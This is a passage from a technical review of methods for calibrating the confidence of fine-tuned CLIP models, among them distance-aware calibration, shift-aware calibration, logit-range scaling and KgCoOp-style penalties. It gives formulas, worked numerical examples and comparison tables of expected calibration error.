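EuroSAT, where ProGrad's ECE reached 69.06%, raised its average considerably, to 14.53%. Twenty images are far too few to estimate two densities in two dimensions. Without EuroSAT, the average would be 9.1%, still about twice the uncorrected figure.

### Distance between class names

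Wang and colleagues applied the idea of proximity to text. A class name has a text embedding even if nobody has collected images of the class. On StanfordCars, they found that predictions were more overconfident for novel classes far from the base classes, and that a temperature fitted on the base classes made this worse. Their method, distance-aware calibration (DAC), lowers confidence on classes that training has moved away from the base classes.

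DAC starts from the text embedding of a novel class $c$ and finds the $K$ base classes whose text embeddings lie nearest to it. Let $d(c)$ be the mean distance to them. The textual proximity of the class is

$$P(c)=e^{-d(c)}.$$

All embeddings have length one, so $d$ lies between 0 and 2. Wang and colleagues use $K=5$. They tried values of $K$ from 1 to 10 on DTD and SUN397, and even a single neighbour gave most of the benefit.

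Some class names were far from the base classes before any training, so the distance alone would be misleading. DAC therefore computes the proximity twice, once with the learned prompt and once with the hand-written one, and takes the ratio:

$$\gamma(c)=\frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(c)}{P_{\text{zero-shot}}(c)}=e^{-\left(d_{\text{tuned}}(c)-d_{\text{zero-shot}}(c)\right)}.$$

$\gamma$ depends only on how much training changes the distance between the class and the base classes. It is 1 if the distance stays the same and falls below 1 if the distance grows.

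To classify an image $x$, the tuned model first picks its top class $\hat{c}$ in the usual way. DAC then multiplies the logits of all the candidates by that one class's factor:

$$z_c=\gamma(\hat{c})\;\tau\cos\bigl(\phi(x),\psi(t'_c)\bigr),$$

where $t'_c$ is the learned prompt for class $c$. This acts as a temperature of $1/\gamma$ chosen separately for each predicted class, so the prediction itself stays the same. When the model predicts a base class, $\gamma$ is 1.

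Suppose the mean distance grows from 0.6 to 0.9. DAC then multiplies the logits by $e^{-0.3}=0.74$, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1.35. With two candidates, a confidence of 95% corresponds to a logit gap of 2.94. DAC shrinks the gap to 2.18, and confidence falls to about 90%. With 100 candidates, if the 99 losing ones have equal logits, the same factor lowers confidence from 95% to 73%. Real cases lie somewhere between these, but the size of the correction depends on the competing classes as well as on the distance.

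### What DAC achieved

DAC cut CoOp's average ECE on novel classes from 13.84% to 7.00%, slightly below the 7.56% achieved with a temperature fitted on labelled novel images. The largest reduction was on DTD, from 26.86% to 10.48%. On SUN397, ECE fell from 13.70% to 4.05%. ECE also fell on FGVCAircraft, but was still 17.38%.

Most of the benefit on DTD came at high confidence. In the bin ending at 90%, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 41.6 points to 11.4, and the top bin went from 18.6 points overconfident to 0.9 points underconfident. The bin ending at 70% still had a gap of 24.1 points. Rescaling moves many predictions to lower bins, so the bins don't hold the same predictions before and after.

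ECE misses some of the remaining error. Xiong and colleagues devised a stricter metric that also groups images by proximity, and CoOp with DAC scores 9.02% on it. They give the example of a model that reports 70% confidence on every image but is right on 50% of unusual images and 90% of typical ones. If there are equally many of each, the model's ECE is zero, while the stricter metric gives 20%.

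DAC did little for methods that already keep their text embeddings near the zero-shot ones, because its formula gives a factor close to 1 for an embedding that has hardly moved. KgCoOp's ECE, for example, only fell from 4.36% to 4.32%.

DAC also cut the ECE on StanfordCars from 12.50% to 5.16%, even though CoOp's overconfidence there comes entirely from lost accuracy. Lowering confidence helps an overconfident model whatever the cause, so DAC's success isn't good evidence that distance between class names causes the problem. DAC also doesn't recover the accuracy that CoOp lost on novel classes, and Sharifdeen and colleagues object that it leaves the distorted embedding space unchanged.

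DAC helped less after full fine-tuning. With FLYP, it reduced average ECE on novel classes from 13.27% to 10.40%. ECE fell from 12.30% to 6.49% on DTD, but only from 20.58% to 19.09% on Flowers102. The gain may be smaller because FLYP also updates the image encoder, and distances between class names don't reflect changes in the image embeddings. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

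In a direct comparison using CoOp on ImageNet, DAC reduced ECE on the novel classes from 10.69% to 5.67%, density-ratio calibration reduced it to 8.08%, and the two together reduced it to 3.29%. DAC increased inference time from 0.12 to 0.13 seconds, whereas density-ratio calibration took 15.88 seconds because it has to find each test image's neighbours among the held-out images. The combination may well do worse on other datasets, because only ImageNet has a large calibration set and density-ratio calibration raised CoOp's calibration error on seven of the other ten.

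### Where DAC overcorrects

Two later groups ran DAC again. In *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025), Lv, Chen and colleagues used five prompt-learning methods on the 11 datasets. In October 2026, Ahamed and colleagues used nine methods on ten datasets, leaving out ImageNet. The nine include two newer methods, HiCroPL, which passes information in both directions between text and image prompts, and MMRL, which learns a representation space shared by text and images. The table shows novel-class ECE before and after DAC, in percent.

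| Method | Wang and colleagues | Lv and colleagues | Ahamed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 13.84 → 7.00 | – | 12.63 → 7.13 |
| ProDA | 4.27 → 3.99 | – | 9.03 → 4.15 |
| CoCoOp | 6.29 → 4.82 | 5.44 → 5.70 | 5.55 → 5.15 |
| MaPLe | 5.77 → 4.61 | 7.80 → 5.91 | 6.18 → 4.86 |
| ProGrad | 4.22 → 3.74 | 5.04 → 6.13 | 4.52 → 3.91 |
| PromptSRC | 3.84 → 3.63 | 4.29 → 4.55 | 4.57 → 3.81 |
| KgCoOp | 4.36 → 4.32 | 3.98 → 4.11 | 3.90 → 4.57 |
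| HiCroPL | – | – | 3.69 → 3.75 |
| MMRL | – | – | 3.72 → 4.95 |

DAC reliably helps when the starting error is large. In the runs by Ahamed and colleagues, it lowered the average error from 5.98% to 4.70%, and CoOp and ProDA account for about 90% of that improvement. When the starting error is below about 5%, results conflict across studies on whether DAC helps at all. Ahamed and colleagues describe the rise in error for MMRL as overcorrection, meaning that DAC lowers confidence that was already about right. The 2024 results include milder cases, such as ProDA on the novel classes of ImageNet, where ECE rose from 1.59% to 2.42%.

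Sharifdeen and colleagues also list DAC among their baselines, but their figures for CoOp with DAC shouldn't count as another test of it. Those figures match the 2024 figures on every dataset, even though their error for uncorrected CoOp is different.

The overcorrection isn't very surprising, because DAC doesn't measure how overconfident the model is. It assumes that the model is overconfident when it predicts a class that has moved away from the base classes, and that the right factor is exactly $e^{-\Delta d}$, where $\Delta d$ is the growth in distance. But $e^{-2\Delta d}$ or $e^{-\Delta d/2}$ would have fitted some datasets better. The plain exponential is too weak for CoOp on aircraft and too strong for MMRL. DAC has no strength parameter to tune, which is convenient when there are no labels from the novel classes, but it also means that DAC can't adapt to a method that is already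 well calibrated.

DAC also requires the list of base classes, which someone who downloads a tuned model may not have. Its factor depends on the predicted class. When the candidates include both base and novel classes, the model can mistake an image of a novel class for a base class. The factor is then 1, which leaves the confidence in the wrong answer unchanged. The base-to-novel protocol tests the two groups separately, so the results don't cover this case.

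### Comparing the logits with zero-shot CLIP

Lv and colleagues propose a correction that does not use the base classes at all. They called it contrast-aware calibration (CAC) in 2025, and a revision of July 2026 uses the name shift-aware calibration. It runs zero-shot CLIP and the tuned model on the same image and measures how far apart their outputs are. Let $z$ be the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of logits, after normalisation. The first version turns this into a weight,

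$$\gamma=\alpha e^{-kz},\qquad \alpha=1.10,\quad k=15,$$

and multiplies the tuned model's logits by

$$\hat{\gamma}=\begin{cases}\gamma & \text{if } 0.9\le\gamma\le 1,\\ \gamma^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the two models agree perfectly, $z$ is 0 and $\gamma$ is 1.10, so CAC multiplies the logits by $\gamma^2 = 1.21$. This raises a two-class confidence of 90% to about 93%. At $z=0.02$, $\gamma$ is 0.81 and its square is 0.66, which lowers a confidence of 95% to 88%. The correction raises confidence when $z$ is below about 0.006 and lowers it when $z$ is above that. CAC can therefore correct both underconfidence and overconfidence, and it can adjust each image separately, whereas DAC has only one factor per class.

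CAC lowered novel-class ECE for all five methods. MaPLe went from 7.80% to 5.35%, CoCoOp from 5.44% to 4.24%, ProGrad from 5.04% to 4.04%, PromptSRC from 4.29% to 3.47%, and KgCoOp from 3.98% to 3.85%. CAC also helped on the base classes, where it lowered KgCoOp's ECE from 5.87% to 4.10%. Histogram binning and isotonic regression did badly on the base classes, and both raised CoCoOp's ECE from 3.60% to more than 7%.

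These results depend heavily on the two constants. Raising $k$ from 15 to 20 gives 8.14% for MaPLe and 8.20% for ProGrad, both worse than with no correction. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1.10 to 1.05 gives 7.09% for ProGrad. Lv and colleagues name manual tuning as a limitation. The default values are also the best of those they tried for four of the five methods, on the same 11 datasets used for the main results, so the reported gains are probably somewhat inflated.

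The CAC evaluation leaves out CoOp on the grounds that its accuracy is too low for calibration to matter much. This omission is unfortunate because the case for CAC is least clear for CoOp. Training is meant to change the model's answers on the base classes, but CAC assigns lower confidence when those answers depart from zero-shot CLIP's. Methods such as KgCoOp and PromptSRC stay close to zero-shot CLIP by design and are underconfident on the base classes, so they benefit when CAC sharpens their predictions. CoOp has no such constraint. If training improves its predictions by moving its base-class logits far from zero-shot CLIP's, CAC would make correct predictions underconfident.

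The 2026 revision adds tests on other datasets and under covariate shift, and reports a statistical dependence between the logit shift and ECE across methods and datasets. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) presents a newer method that also uses the model before adaptation as its reference. It is designed for prompts tuned at test time, and learns a temperature from a single unlabelled image to close the confidence gap caused by the tuning.

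## Few-shot adapters and the growth of the logit range

CAC compares a tuned model's logits with those of zero-shot CLIP for the same image. In *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) had already made a simpler comparison, of the logit range, which is the largest logit minus the smallest for one image. They argued that adaptation makes CLIP overconfident by widening this range. Their tests mostly involve covariate shift.

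### Adapters on shifted images

They ran the standard covariate-shift test, training each method on ImageNet and testing it on the four shifted datasets. They used CLIP with two different image encoders, ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, an older and less accurate convolutional network.

Murugesan and colleagues tested three adapters besides CLIP-Adapter. Tip-Adapter stores the features of the training images with their labels, and raises a class's logit when a new image resembles the stored images of that class. They used Tip-Adapter-F, which also trains the stored features. TaskRes adds a trainable vector to each class's text embedding. ZS-LP is a linear classifier whose weights start as the zero-shot text embeddings. The table gives averages over the four shifted datasets, in percent.

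| Method | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | ECE, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, ViT-B/16 | ECE, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 40.6 | 7.18 | 57.2 | 4.78 |
| ZS-LP | 36.3 | 18.56 | 53.6 | 12.93 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 34.1 | 15.45 | 50.6 | 7.82 |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 41.5 | 19.04 | 35.9 | 63.63 |
| TaskRes | 41.2 | 11.25 | 58.0 | 7.52 |
| CoOp | 40.9 | 10.97 | 58.4 | 6.61 |
| CoCoOp | 43.4 | 7.69 | 59.7 | 4.83 |
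| ProGrad | 42.3 | 7.66 | – | – |
| MaPLe | – | – | 60.1 | 4.13 |

All four adapters are worse calibrated than zero-shot CLIP with both encoders. Prompt learning harms calibration less. CoOp clearly raises ECE, but CoCoOp and ProGrad keep it close to the zero-shot value and MaPLe lowers it. Test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts the prompt to each unlabelled test image, raised ECE to 11.81% with ViT-B/16.

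Murugesan and colleagues describe this as a loss of calibration despite better accuracy, but not every adapter improved accuracy. With ViT-B/16, CLIP-Adapter lost 6.5 points of accuracy and its ECE rose by 3.0, so the lost accuracy could explain the whole rise. TaskRes is better evidence that confidence increased. Its accuracy was slightly above zero-shot CLIP's with both encoders, yet its ECE rose by 4.1 points with ResNet-50 and 2.7 with ViT-B/16.

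Calibration failed completely for Tip-Adapter-F with ViT-B/16. Its accuracy and ECE add up to 99.5%, so its confidence must have been nearly 100% on almost every image, whether or not the prediction was correct.

### Norm or range

Murugesan and colleagues split the logit vector $l$ into its length and direction, $l=\|l\|\,\hat{l}$, to explain why cross-entropy training keeps raising confidence on images the model already classifies correctly. The direction determines the predicted class. According to earlier work on conventional classifiers, training keeps increasing the length, or norm, after the model predicts the right class, and this growth causes overconfidence. Logit normalization, a method from 2022, therefore holds the norm constant during training.

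Murugesan and colleagues reject this explanation for CLIP, using two short propositions. Proposition 1 takes logits that are all zero or above and adds the same positive number $a$ to each. The norm grows, but the probabilities stay the same, because the extra factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{l_k+a}}{\sum_j e^{l_j+a}}=\frac{e^a\,e^{l_k}}{e^a\sum_j e^{l_j}}=\frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}.$$

Proposition 2 multiplies all the logits by a number $a>1$. The range $R(l)=\max(l)-\min(l)$ grows to $aR(l)$, and the confidence in the top class $k$ grows too. One can see why by writing that confidence in terms of the top class's lead over each class:

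$$p_k=\frac{1}{\sum_j e^{-(l_k-l_j)}}.$$

Multiplying by $a$ increases every lead, so every term in the sum shrinks except the top class's own, which stays at 1.

Their measurements point the same way. In the adapted models with worse calibration than zero-shot CLIP, the average norm had fallen and the average range had risen. This is less strange than it sounds. For $K$ logits with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the norm is

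$$\|l\|=\sqrt{K\,(m^2+s^2)}.$$

CLIP's logits for one image tend to lie well above zero and fairly close together, so their norm mostly reflects their mean, which has no effect on the softmax. For example, 1,000 logits with a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 2 have a norm of 447. If training lowers the mean to 12 and doubles the standard deviation to 4, the norm falls to 400, even though the logits have spread out.

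Murugesan and colleagues also trained two methods with logit normalization and tested them on the shifted datasets, using ResNet-50. ECE rose from 11.25% to 14.40% for TaskRes and from 10.97% to 18.66% for CoOp. Holding the norm fixed evidently doesn't calibrate CLIP, although the result may depend on the value chosen.

### What the range explains

The argument against the norm is convincing, but the argument for the range is weaker. Multiplying the logits by $a$ also multiplies their norm by $a$, so Proposition 2 would still be true with "norm" in place of "range". The proposition shows that scaling up all the logits by the same factor raises confidence, which is temperature scaling in reverse, but it doesn't show that adaptation scales them this way.

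If the stretching is uneven, the range can be a poor guide to confidence, because it measures the gap between the top class and the lowest logit, while confidence depends mainly on the classes closest to the top. The logits (26, 25, 20) have a range of 6 and the logits (26, 25, 10) a range of 16, but both give the top class a probability of 73% because the third class is too far behind to matter in either case. The logits (26, 21, 20) also have a range of 6, but they give the top class a probability of 99%.

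The range does put a ceiling on confidence. With $K$ classes, confidence is highest when all the losing classes tie for last place, which gives

$$p_{\max}\le\frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-R}}.$$

With 1,000 classes, a logit range of 6 limits confidence to 29%, while a range of 15 allows up to 99.97%. A narrow range therefore rules out high confidence, but confidence can take almost any value when the range is wide.

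Neither proposition involves accuracy. If adaptation made the model right more often, higher confidence would be appropriate, so a wider range alone can't establish miscalibration. The evidence that the range is a cause comes from the measured correlation and the effect of changing the range. The paper calls the wider range "the underlying cause" in its abstract, but says only that it "might be a potential cause" in its conclusion.

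Lv and colleagues, in the 2026 revision of their paper, give some support to the general picture that logits keep moving after the model has stopped improving. They followed MaPLe through training on StanfordCars. At first accuracy rose and ECE fell, while the logits stayed close to zero-shot CLIP's. Then accuracy on the base classes levelled off, but the logits kept moving away and ECE began to rise. Accuracy on the novel classes eventually fell. Lv and colleagues call this evidence "illustrative rather than causal". They also measured the average change in the logits rather than the range, and adding a constant to all the logits would affect that measure but leave the range unchanged.

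### Three ways to restore the zero-shot range

Murugesan and colleagues propose to keep each image's logits within the range that zero-shot CLIP gives for the same image. Their simplest method, sample-adaptive logit scaling (SaLS), does this after training. Write $R$ for the adapted model's range on an image, and $R_{\text{zs}}$ and $\min(l_{\text{zs}})$ for the range and smallest logit of zero-shot CLIP. Each logit becomes

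$$l'_k=\frac{R_{\text{zs}}}{R}\,\bigl(l_k-\min(l)\bigr)+\min(l_{\text{zs}}).$$

SaLS rescales each image's logits so that the smallest and largest equal those of zero-shot CLIP. Since adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax, this is equivalent to temperature scaling with a separate temperature $T=R/R_{\text{zs}}$ for each image, where $R$ and $R_{\text{zs}}$ are the logit ranges of the adapted and zero-shot models. SaLS needs no labels and can't change the predicted class.

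Suppose the adapted model gives logits of 15, 12 and 0, and zero-shot CLIP has a range of 6 on the same image. The adapted model's top logit exceeds the second by 3, and its confidence is 95%. SaLS multiplies the logits by 6/15, or 0.4, which reduces the gap to 1.2 and the confidence to 77%. If the adapted model's range were narrower than zero-shot CLIP's, SaLS would raise its confidence instead.

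SaLS adds little computation for most adapters, because the image encoder is frozen and both models use the same image features. MaPLe changes the image encoder, so each image has to be encoded twice, once with the original encoder and once with the changed one.

ZS-Norm applies the same formula during training, rescaling the logits to the zero-shot range before computing the cross-entropy loss. The formula divides out the scale of the raw logits, so doubling all of them would leave $l'$ and the loss unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't constrain the scale of the raw logits. Murugesan and colleagues similarly suspect that ZS-Norm fails to control the range before normalization.

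The third method, Penalty, leaves the logits as they are and adds a cost for those outside the zero-shot limits:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\sum_i\sum_k\Bigl[\text{ReLU}\bigl(l_{ik}-\max(l_i^{\text{zs}})\bigr)+\text{ReLU}\bigl(\min(l_i^{\text{zs}})-l_{ik}\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $i$ runs over the training images and $k$ over the classes, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The added loss is zero for a logit inside the limits and grows in proportion to its distance outside them. Murugesan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10 for every method. Penalty is stricter than their theory requires. If training added 5 to every logit, the loss would increase, although by Proposition 1 the model's confidence would not change.

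### How well the fixes work

The table gives the average ECE over the four shifted datasets with ViT-B/16, in percent.

| Method | Uncorrected | ZS-Norm | Penalty | SaLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZS-LP | 12.93 | 7.08 | 10.89 | 8.81 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 7.82 | 12.53 | 6.38 | 4.38 |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 63.63 | 58.27 | 40.98 | 44.37 |
| TaskRes | 7.52 | 5.72 | 6.65 | 6.21 |
| CoOp | 6.61 | 4.35 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
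| CoCoOp | 4.83 | 3.94 | 3.89 | 4.81 |
| MaPLe | 4.13 | 3.59 | 3.78 | 4.38 |

Murugesan and colleagues recommend SaLS as the best of the three. With ResNet-50, it has the lowest ECE for four of the seven methods they tested, including Tip-Adapter-F, where it reduces ECE from 19.04% to 8.13%. With ViT-B/16, it is best only for CLIP-Adapter, and it slightly raises ECE for MaPLe. Penalty is the most dependable, since it lowers ECE in all 14 combinations of method and encoder.

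ZS-Norm calibrated CLIP-Adapter poorly, probably because it left the model severely underconfident. With ResNet-50, ECE was 36.47% on ImageNet-V2, where accuracy was 45.8%, but only 4.09% on ImageNet-A, where accuracy was 13.7%. If the model had been overconfident on ImageNet-V2, its mean confidence would have been about 82% there but at most 18% on ImageNet-A. A mean confidence of about 9% on ImageNet-V2 is much more plausible. Such underconfidence would be expected if the scale of the raw logits had drifted too low.

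Penalty also improved accuracy, sometimes by a lot. For Tip-Adapter-F with ViT-B/16, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 49.2% while ECE fell by 22.7 points. The 13.3-point gain in accuracy could account for more than half of that fall.

SaLS is a cleaner test of the explanation because it gives every image its zero-shot logit range without changing accuracy. For CoOp, it removed 83% of the increase in ECE over zero-shot CLIP with ResNet-50 and 93% with ViT-B/16. For TaskRes, it removed only about half. TaskRes is at least as accurate as zero-shot CLIP on these datasets, so the rest of the increase must come from how its logits are distributed within the range or from which images it gets wrong.

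Tip-Adapter-F is the clearest evidence that equal logit ranges do not give equal confidence. After SaLS, its ranges with ViT-B/16 were the same as zero-shot CLIP's, but its ECE was still 44.37%. Lower accuracy explains about 21 points of the remaining difference in ECE from zero-shot CLIP. The rest comes from higher confidence, which still averaged about 80%, compared with at most 62% for zero-shot CLIP.

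As with DAC, some of the improvement may come simply from lowering confidence. A useful control would be to divide every image's logits by the average SaLS temperature. If that worked as well as SaLS, the image-by-image ranges would have contributed nothing. Murugesan and colleagues compared SaLS with other methods that need no labels, but not with this one.

SaLS uses zero-shot CLIP as its reference, so it tends to bring back zero-shot CLIP's calibration errors too. On ImageNet-R, zero-shot CLIP with ViT-B/16 has an ECE of 3.56%, and adaptation often improves on this. SaLS undid part of the improvement for five of the seven methods, for example raising CoOp's ECE from 0.64% to 2.73% and TaskRes's from 0.78% to 1.57%.

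The same happened when prompts that CoOp had learned on ImageNet were tested on ten other datasets with new classes. With ViT-B/16, SaLS cut the average ECE from 6.48% to 4.45%, compared with 3.75% for zero-shot CLIP. The largest reduction was on DTD, from 14.07% to 2.73%. SaLS raised the ECE on Caltech101, OxfordPets and Food101, where CoOp was already well calibrated.

Shrinking the range below the zero-shot level makes calibration much worse. With ResNet-50, CoOp's ECE on the shifted ImageNet datasets was 7.82% at the zero-shot range, 24.44% at half of it and 37.72% at a quarter. CLIP-Adapter's ECE was 8.95%, 21.31% and 31.51%. CoOp still classified 40.9% of the images correctly, so an ECE of 37.72% means its mean confidence had dropped to about 3%. The zero-shot range works as a target only because zero-shot CLIP is fairly well calibrated.

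ZS-Norm and Penalty require retraining the adapter, which is a practical drawback. In *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026) describe this as a common limitation of methods that calibrate during training, including constraints on the logit range. Penalty is still used as a baseline for newer training losses, including the one Sharifdeen and colleagues proposed in 2026.

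### When the images are familiar

SaLS is well suited to covariate shift, where the adapted model is often about as accurate as zero-shot CLIP. On images like those in training, adapters are usually much more accurate than zero-shot CLIP. *BayesAdapter* (Morales-Álvarez, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2024), which develops a Bayesian adapter, also tests SaLS on such images. Jose Dolz co-authored both this paper and the SaLS paper.

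They trained seven adapters on each of the 11 standard datasets, with between 1 and 32 images per class, and tested them on new images of the same classes. LP is an ordinary linear classifier that starts from random weights. CrossModal trains a linear classifier on class names as well as images. LP++ adds each class's text embedding, scaled by a learned weight, to a linear classifier. Like ZS-LP, CLAP is a linear classifier that starts from the text embeddings $t_c$, but it adds a penalty $\sum_c\lambda_c\|w_c-t_c\|^2$ for moving its weights $w_c$ away from them. The table gives averages with ResNet-50, in percent.

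| Adapter | Accuracy | ECE | ECE with SaLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 54.1 | 24.31 | 24.87 |
| Tip-Adapter | 62.8 | 7.77 | 6.20 |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 67.7 | 5.87 | 9.04 |
| CrossModal | 69.0 | 4.61 | 9.71 |
| TaskRes | 69.8 | 5.73 | 10.45 |
| LP++ | 69.8 | 13.81 | 9.87 |
| CLAP | 70.2 | 6.59 | 10.33 |

SaLS raised ECE for five of the seven adapters. The five most accurate adapters had ECEs between 4.6% and 13.8% without SaLS, and between 9.0% and 10.5% with it. Zero-shot accuracy probably explains why the values became so similar. Murugesan and colleagues report a zero-shot accuracy of 58.7% with ResNet-50, averaged over ten of these datasets. If SaLS returns an adapter's confidence to roughly the zero-shot level, an adapter that is right 69% of the time becomes about 10 points underconfident.

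LP++ improved because it started out even more underconfident than that. SaLS must have raised its confidence, which implies that LP++'s logit ranges tended to be narrower than zero-shot CLIP's.

Underconfidence was common even without SaLS. Morales-Álvarez and colleagues found the older adapters (LP and both versions of Tip-Adapter) overconfident, but CrossModal, TaskRes, LP++ and CLAP underconfident. A growing logit range therefore doesn't make every adapter overconfident, because accuracy can grow faster than confidence. TaskRes is underconfident on familiar images but seems overconfident on shifted ones, where its ECE is higher without any loss of accuracy. If so, correcting its confidence for one kind of image would worsen its calibration on the other.

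With more training images, CLAP's accuracy improved but its calibration worsened. Morales-Álvarez and colleagues think CLAP's penalty becomes too restrictive when there is more training data. KgCoOp's penalty has a similar effect on the base classes.

The image encoder also matters a good deal. With ViT-B/16, TaskRes had an ECE of 4.48% and CrossModal 3.89%, both lower than with ResNet-50. Tip-Adapter-F's ECE rose from 5.87% with ResNet-50 to 29.38% with ViT-B/16, so its poor calibration with ViT-B/16 isn't confined to shifted images. Morales-Álvarez and colleagues kept each adapter's settings the same for all datasets, reasoning that someone with a few images per class has none to spare for tuning. Tip-Adapter is known to be sensitive to its settings, and tuning them for each dataset might well have given better results.

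## Pulling learned prompts back towards zero-shot CLIP

SaLS and CAC use zero-shot CLIP to correct confidence after training. KgCoOp, ProGrad and PromptSRC use it during training to limit how far the model can change. The limits are mainly meant to protect accuracy on new classes, but they also affect calibration. All three methods are much better calibrated than CoOp on new classes, but worse calibrated than CoOp on base classes.

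### KgCoOp's penalty

KgCoOp grew out of a pattern that Yao, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization*, found in CoOp's results. The further training had moved a dataset's text embeddings from their zero-shot positions, the more accuracy CoOp lost on the novel classes. DTD had both the largest movement and the largest loss, about a fifth of zero-shot CLIP's accuracy. KgCoOp therefore penalises the movement:

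$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}\bigl\|w_c-w_c^{\text{zs}}\bigr\|^2.$$

Here $w_c$ is the text embedding of base class $c$ with the learned prompt, $w_c^{\text{zs}}$ is its embedding with the hand-written prompt, and $N$ is the number of base classes. Yao and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 8. At $\lambda=0$, KgCoOp is the same as CoOp. KgCoOp needs to compute the zero-shot embeddings only once, so training takes no longer than CoOp's.

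For embeddings of length one, the squared distance equals $2-2\cos(w_c,w_c^{\text{zs}})$, so a smaller penalty means a higher cosine similarity. Wang, Li and Wei write the penalty as a cosine similarity but print it with a plus sign in the loss. Minimising that loss would push the learned prompt away from the hand-written one, so the sign should be a minus.

On ImageNet, the average squared distance falls from 0.18 without the penalty to 0.006 at $\lambda=8$. For unit-length embeddings, these distances correspond to angles of about 24 and 4 degrees. Even a 4-degree shift can change predictions. An embedding that moves a distance of 0.077, the square root of 0.006, can change its cosine similarity with an image by up to 0.077. Multiplied by the logit scale, this is a change of up to 7.7 logits, and with two classes a lead of 3 logits gives 95% confidence.

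In tests by Yao and colleagues, the penalty lowered CoOp's accuracy on the base classes from 82.6% to 80.7% and raised its accuracy on the novel classes from 68.0% to 73.6%. When they added it to CoCoOp, base accuracy fell by 2.5 points and novel accuracy rose by 3.1. With ProGrad, base accuracy fell by 3.8 points and novel accuracy rose by 4.0.

### Why the base classes become underconfident

Wang, Li and Wei measured the penalty's effect on calibration by adding it to CoOp, MaPLe and CoPrompt, which already encourages agreement with zero-shot CLIP. The table gives the average ECE over the 11 datasets, in percent.

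| Method | Base, without penalty | Base, with penalty | Novel, without penalty | Novel, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 3.07 | 5.82 | 14.49 | 4.48 |
| MaPLe | 2.75 | 4.01 | 5.46 | 4.29 |
| CoPrompt | 2.60 | 4.01 | 5.96 | 4.99 |

For all three methods, the penalty improves calibration on the novel classes and worsens it on the base classes. Wang, Li and Wei attribute this to the penalty keeping text divergence, and therefore confidence, near the zero-shot level. This suits the novel classes, where accuracy is also close to its zero-shot level, but not the base classes, where accuracy rises well above it.

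The explanation is right about the direction, but confidence also rises somewhat. KgCoOp's base accuracy in these runs is 82.3% and its ECE is 5.82%, so its mean confidence is at least 76.5%. By the same reasoning, zero-shot CLIP's mean confidence is at most 73.1%. Confidence therefore rose by at least 3 points, while accuracy rose by nearly 13.

Results from Sharifdeen and colleagues also fit this account. In their 2026 runs, KgCoOp had an ECE of 6.02% on the base classes and 3.71% on the novel ones. Its base-class ECE was highest on Flowers102 and EuroSAT, at about 12% each, where training had raised accuracy by 23 and 29 points. On Food101, accuracy rose by only half a point and the ECE was 1.68%.

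But CoOp's average base-class ECE in those runs was 6.35%, slightly higher than KgCoOp's, so there was no trade-off on average. This is because of FGVCAircraft, where CoOp's ECE was 25.70%. Without that dataset, CoOp averages 4.4% and KgCoOp 6.3%, so there is a trade-off.

KgCoOp is less overconfident than CoOp on the novel classes mostly because it is more accurate. In the 2024 runs by Wang and colleagues, its novel-class accuracy was 9.3 points higher than CoOp's, while its mean confidence was only about 3 points lower, so higher accuracy accounted for roughly three quarters of the reduction in overconfidence.

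### How ProGrad and PromptSRC limit training

ProGrad leaves the training loss alone and changes the steps that training takes. Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-aligned Gradient for Prompt Tuning*, compute two gradients with respect to the context vectors. The first, $G_d$, is the usual gradient of the cross-entropy loss. The second, $G_g$, is the gradient of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between zero-shot CLIP's predictions and those of the tuned model, which measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. Training then uses

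$$G=\begin{cases}G_d & \text{if } G_d\cdot G_g\ge 0,\\[4pt] G_d-\lambda\,\dfrac{G_d\cdot G_g}{\|G_g\|^2}\,G_g & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

ProGrad leaves a step that reduces the cross-entropy loss unchanged if it would also bring the predictions closer to zero-shot CLIP's. If the step would move them further apart, ProGrad reduces the conflicting part by an amount set by $\lambda$. For example, with $G_g=(1,0)$ and $G_d=(-2,3)$, the first component conflicts, and $\lambda=1$ removes it completely, leaving $(0,3)$. Zhu and colleagues use $\lambda=0.8$ when there are 16 images per class, which leaves $(-0.4,3)$ and still allows some movement away from zero-shot CLIP.

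Unlike KgCoOp, ProGrad has no term that pulls a prompt back once it has moved, but its ECE was within 0.2 points of KgCoOp's on both base and novel classes in the 2024 comparison by Wang and colleagues.

PromptSRC keeps the model close to zero-shot CLIP in more ways. It trains vectors in both encoders, so the image embeddings can move as well as the text embeddings. Khattak, Wasim and colleagues (2023), in *Self-regulating Prompts*, add three terms to the loss:

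$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda_1\|v-v^{\text{zs}}\|_1+\lambda_2\|w-w^{\text{zs}}\|_1+\text{KL}.$$

The first two added terms penalise changes to the image embedding $v$ and the text embeddings $w$, using the sum of absolute differences. The third penalises differences between the predictions of the tuned and frozen models. PromptSRC computes the frozen text embeddings by averaging over many hand-written templates instead of using one.

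PromptSRC also averages the learned prompts across training epochs, with weights that follow a bell curve. Khattak and colleagues reason that prompts from the first epochs are not yet trained enough and that later ones become increasingly specific to the training task.

PromptSRC has more constraints than KgCoOp, yet it is less underconfident on the base classes, where its ECE is about 2 points lower. This may be because its training can also improve the image embeddings. But the 2024 comparison tested PromptSRC only as a whole, so it doesn't show which part helps calibration.

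### Applying the penalty to other words

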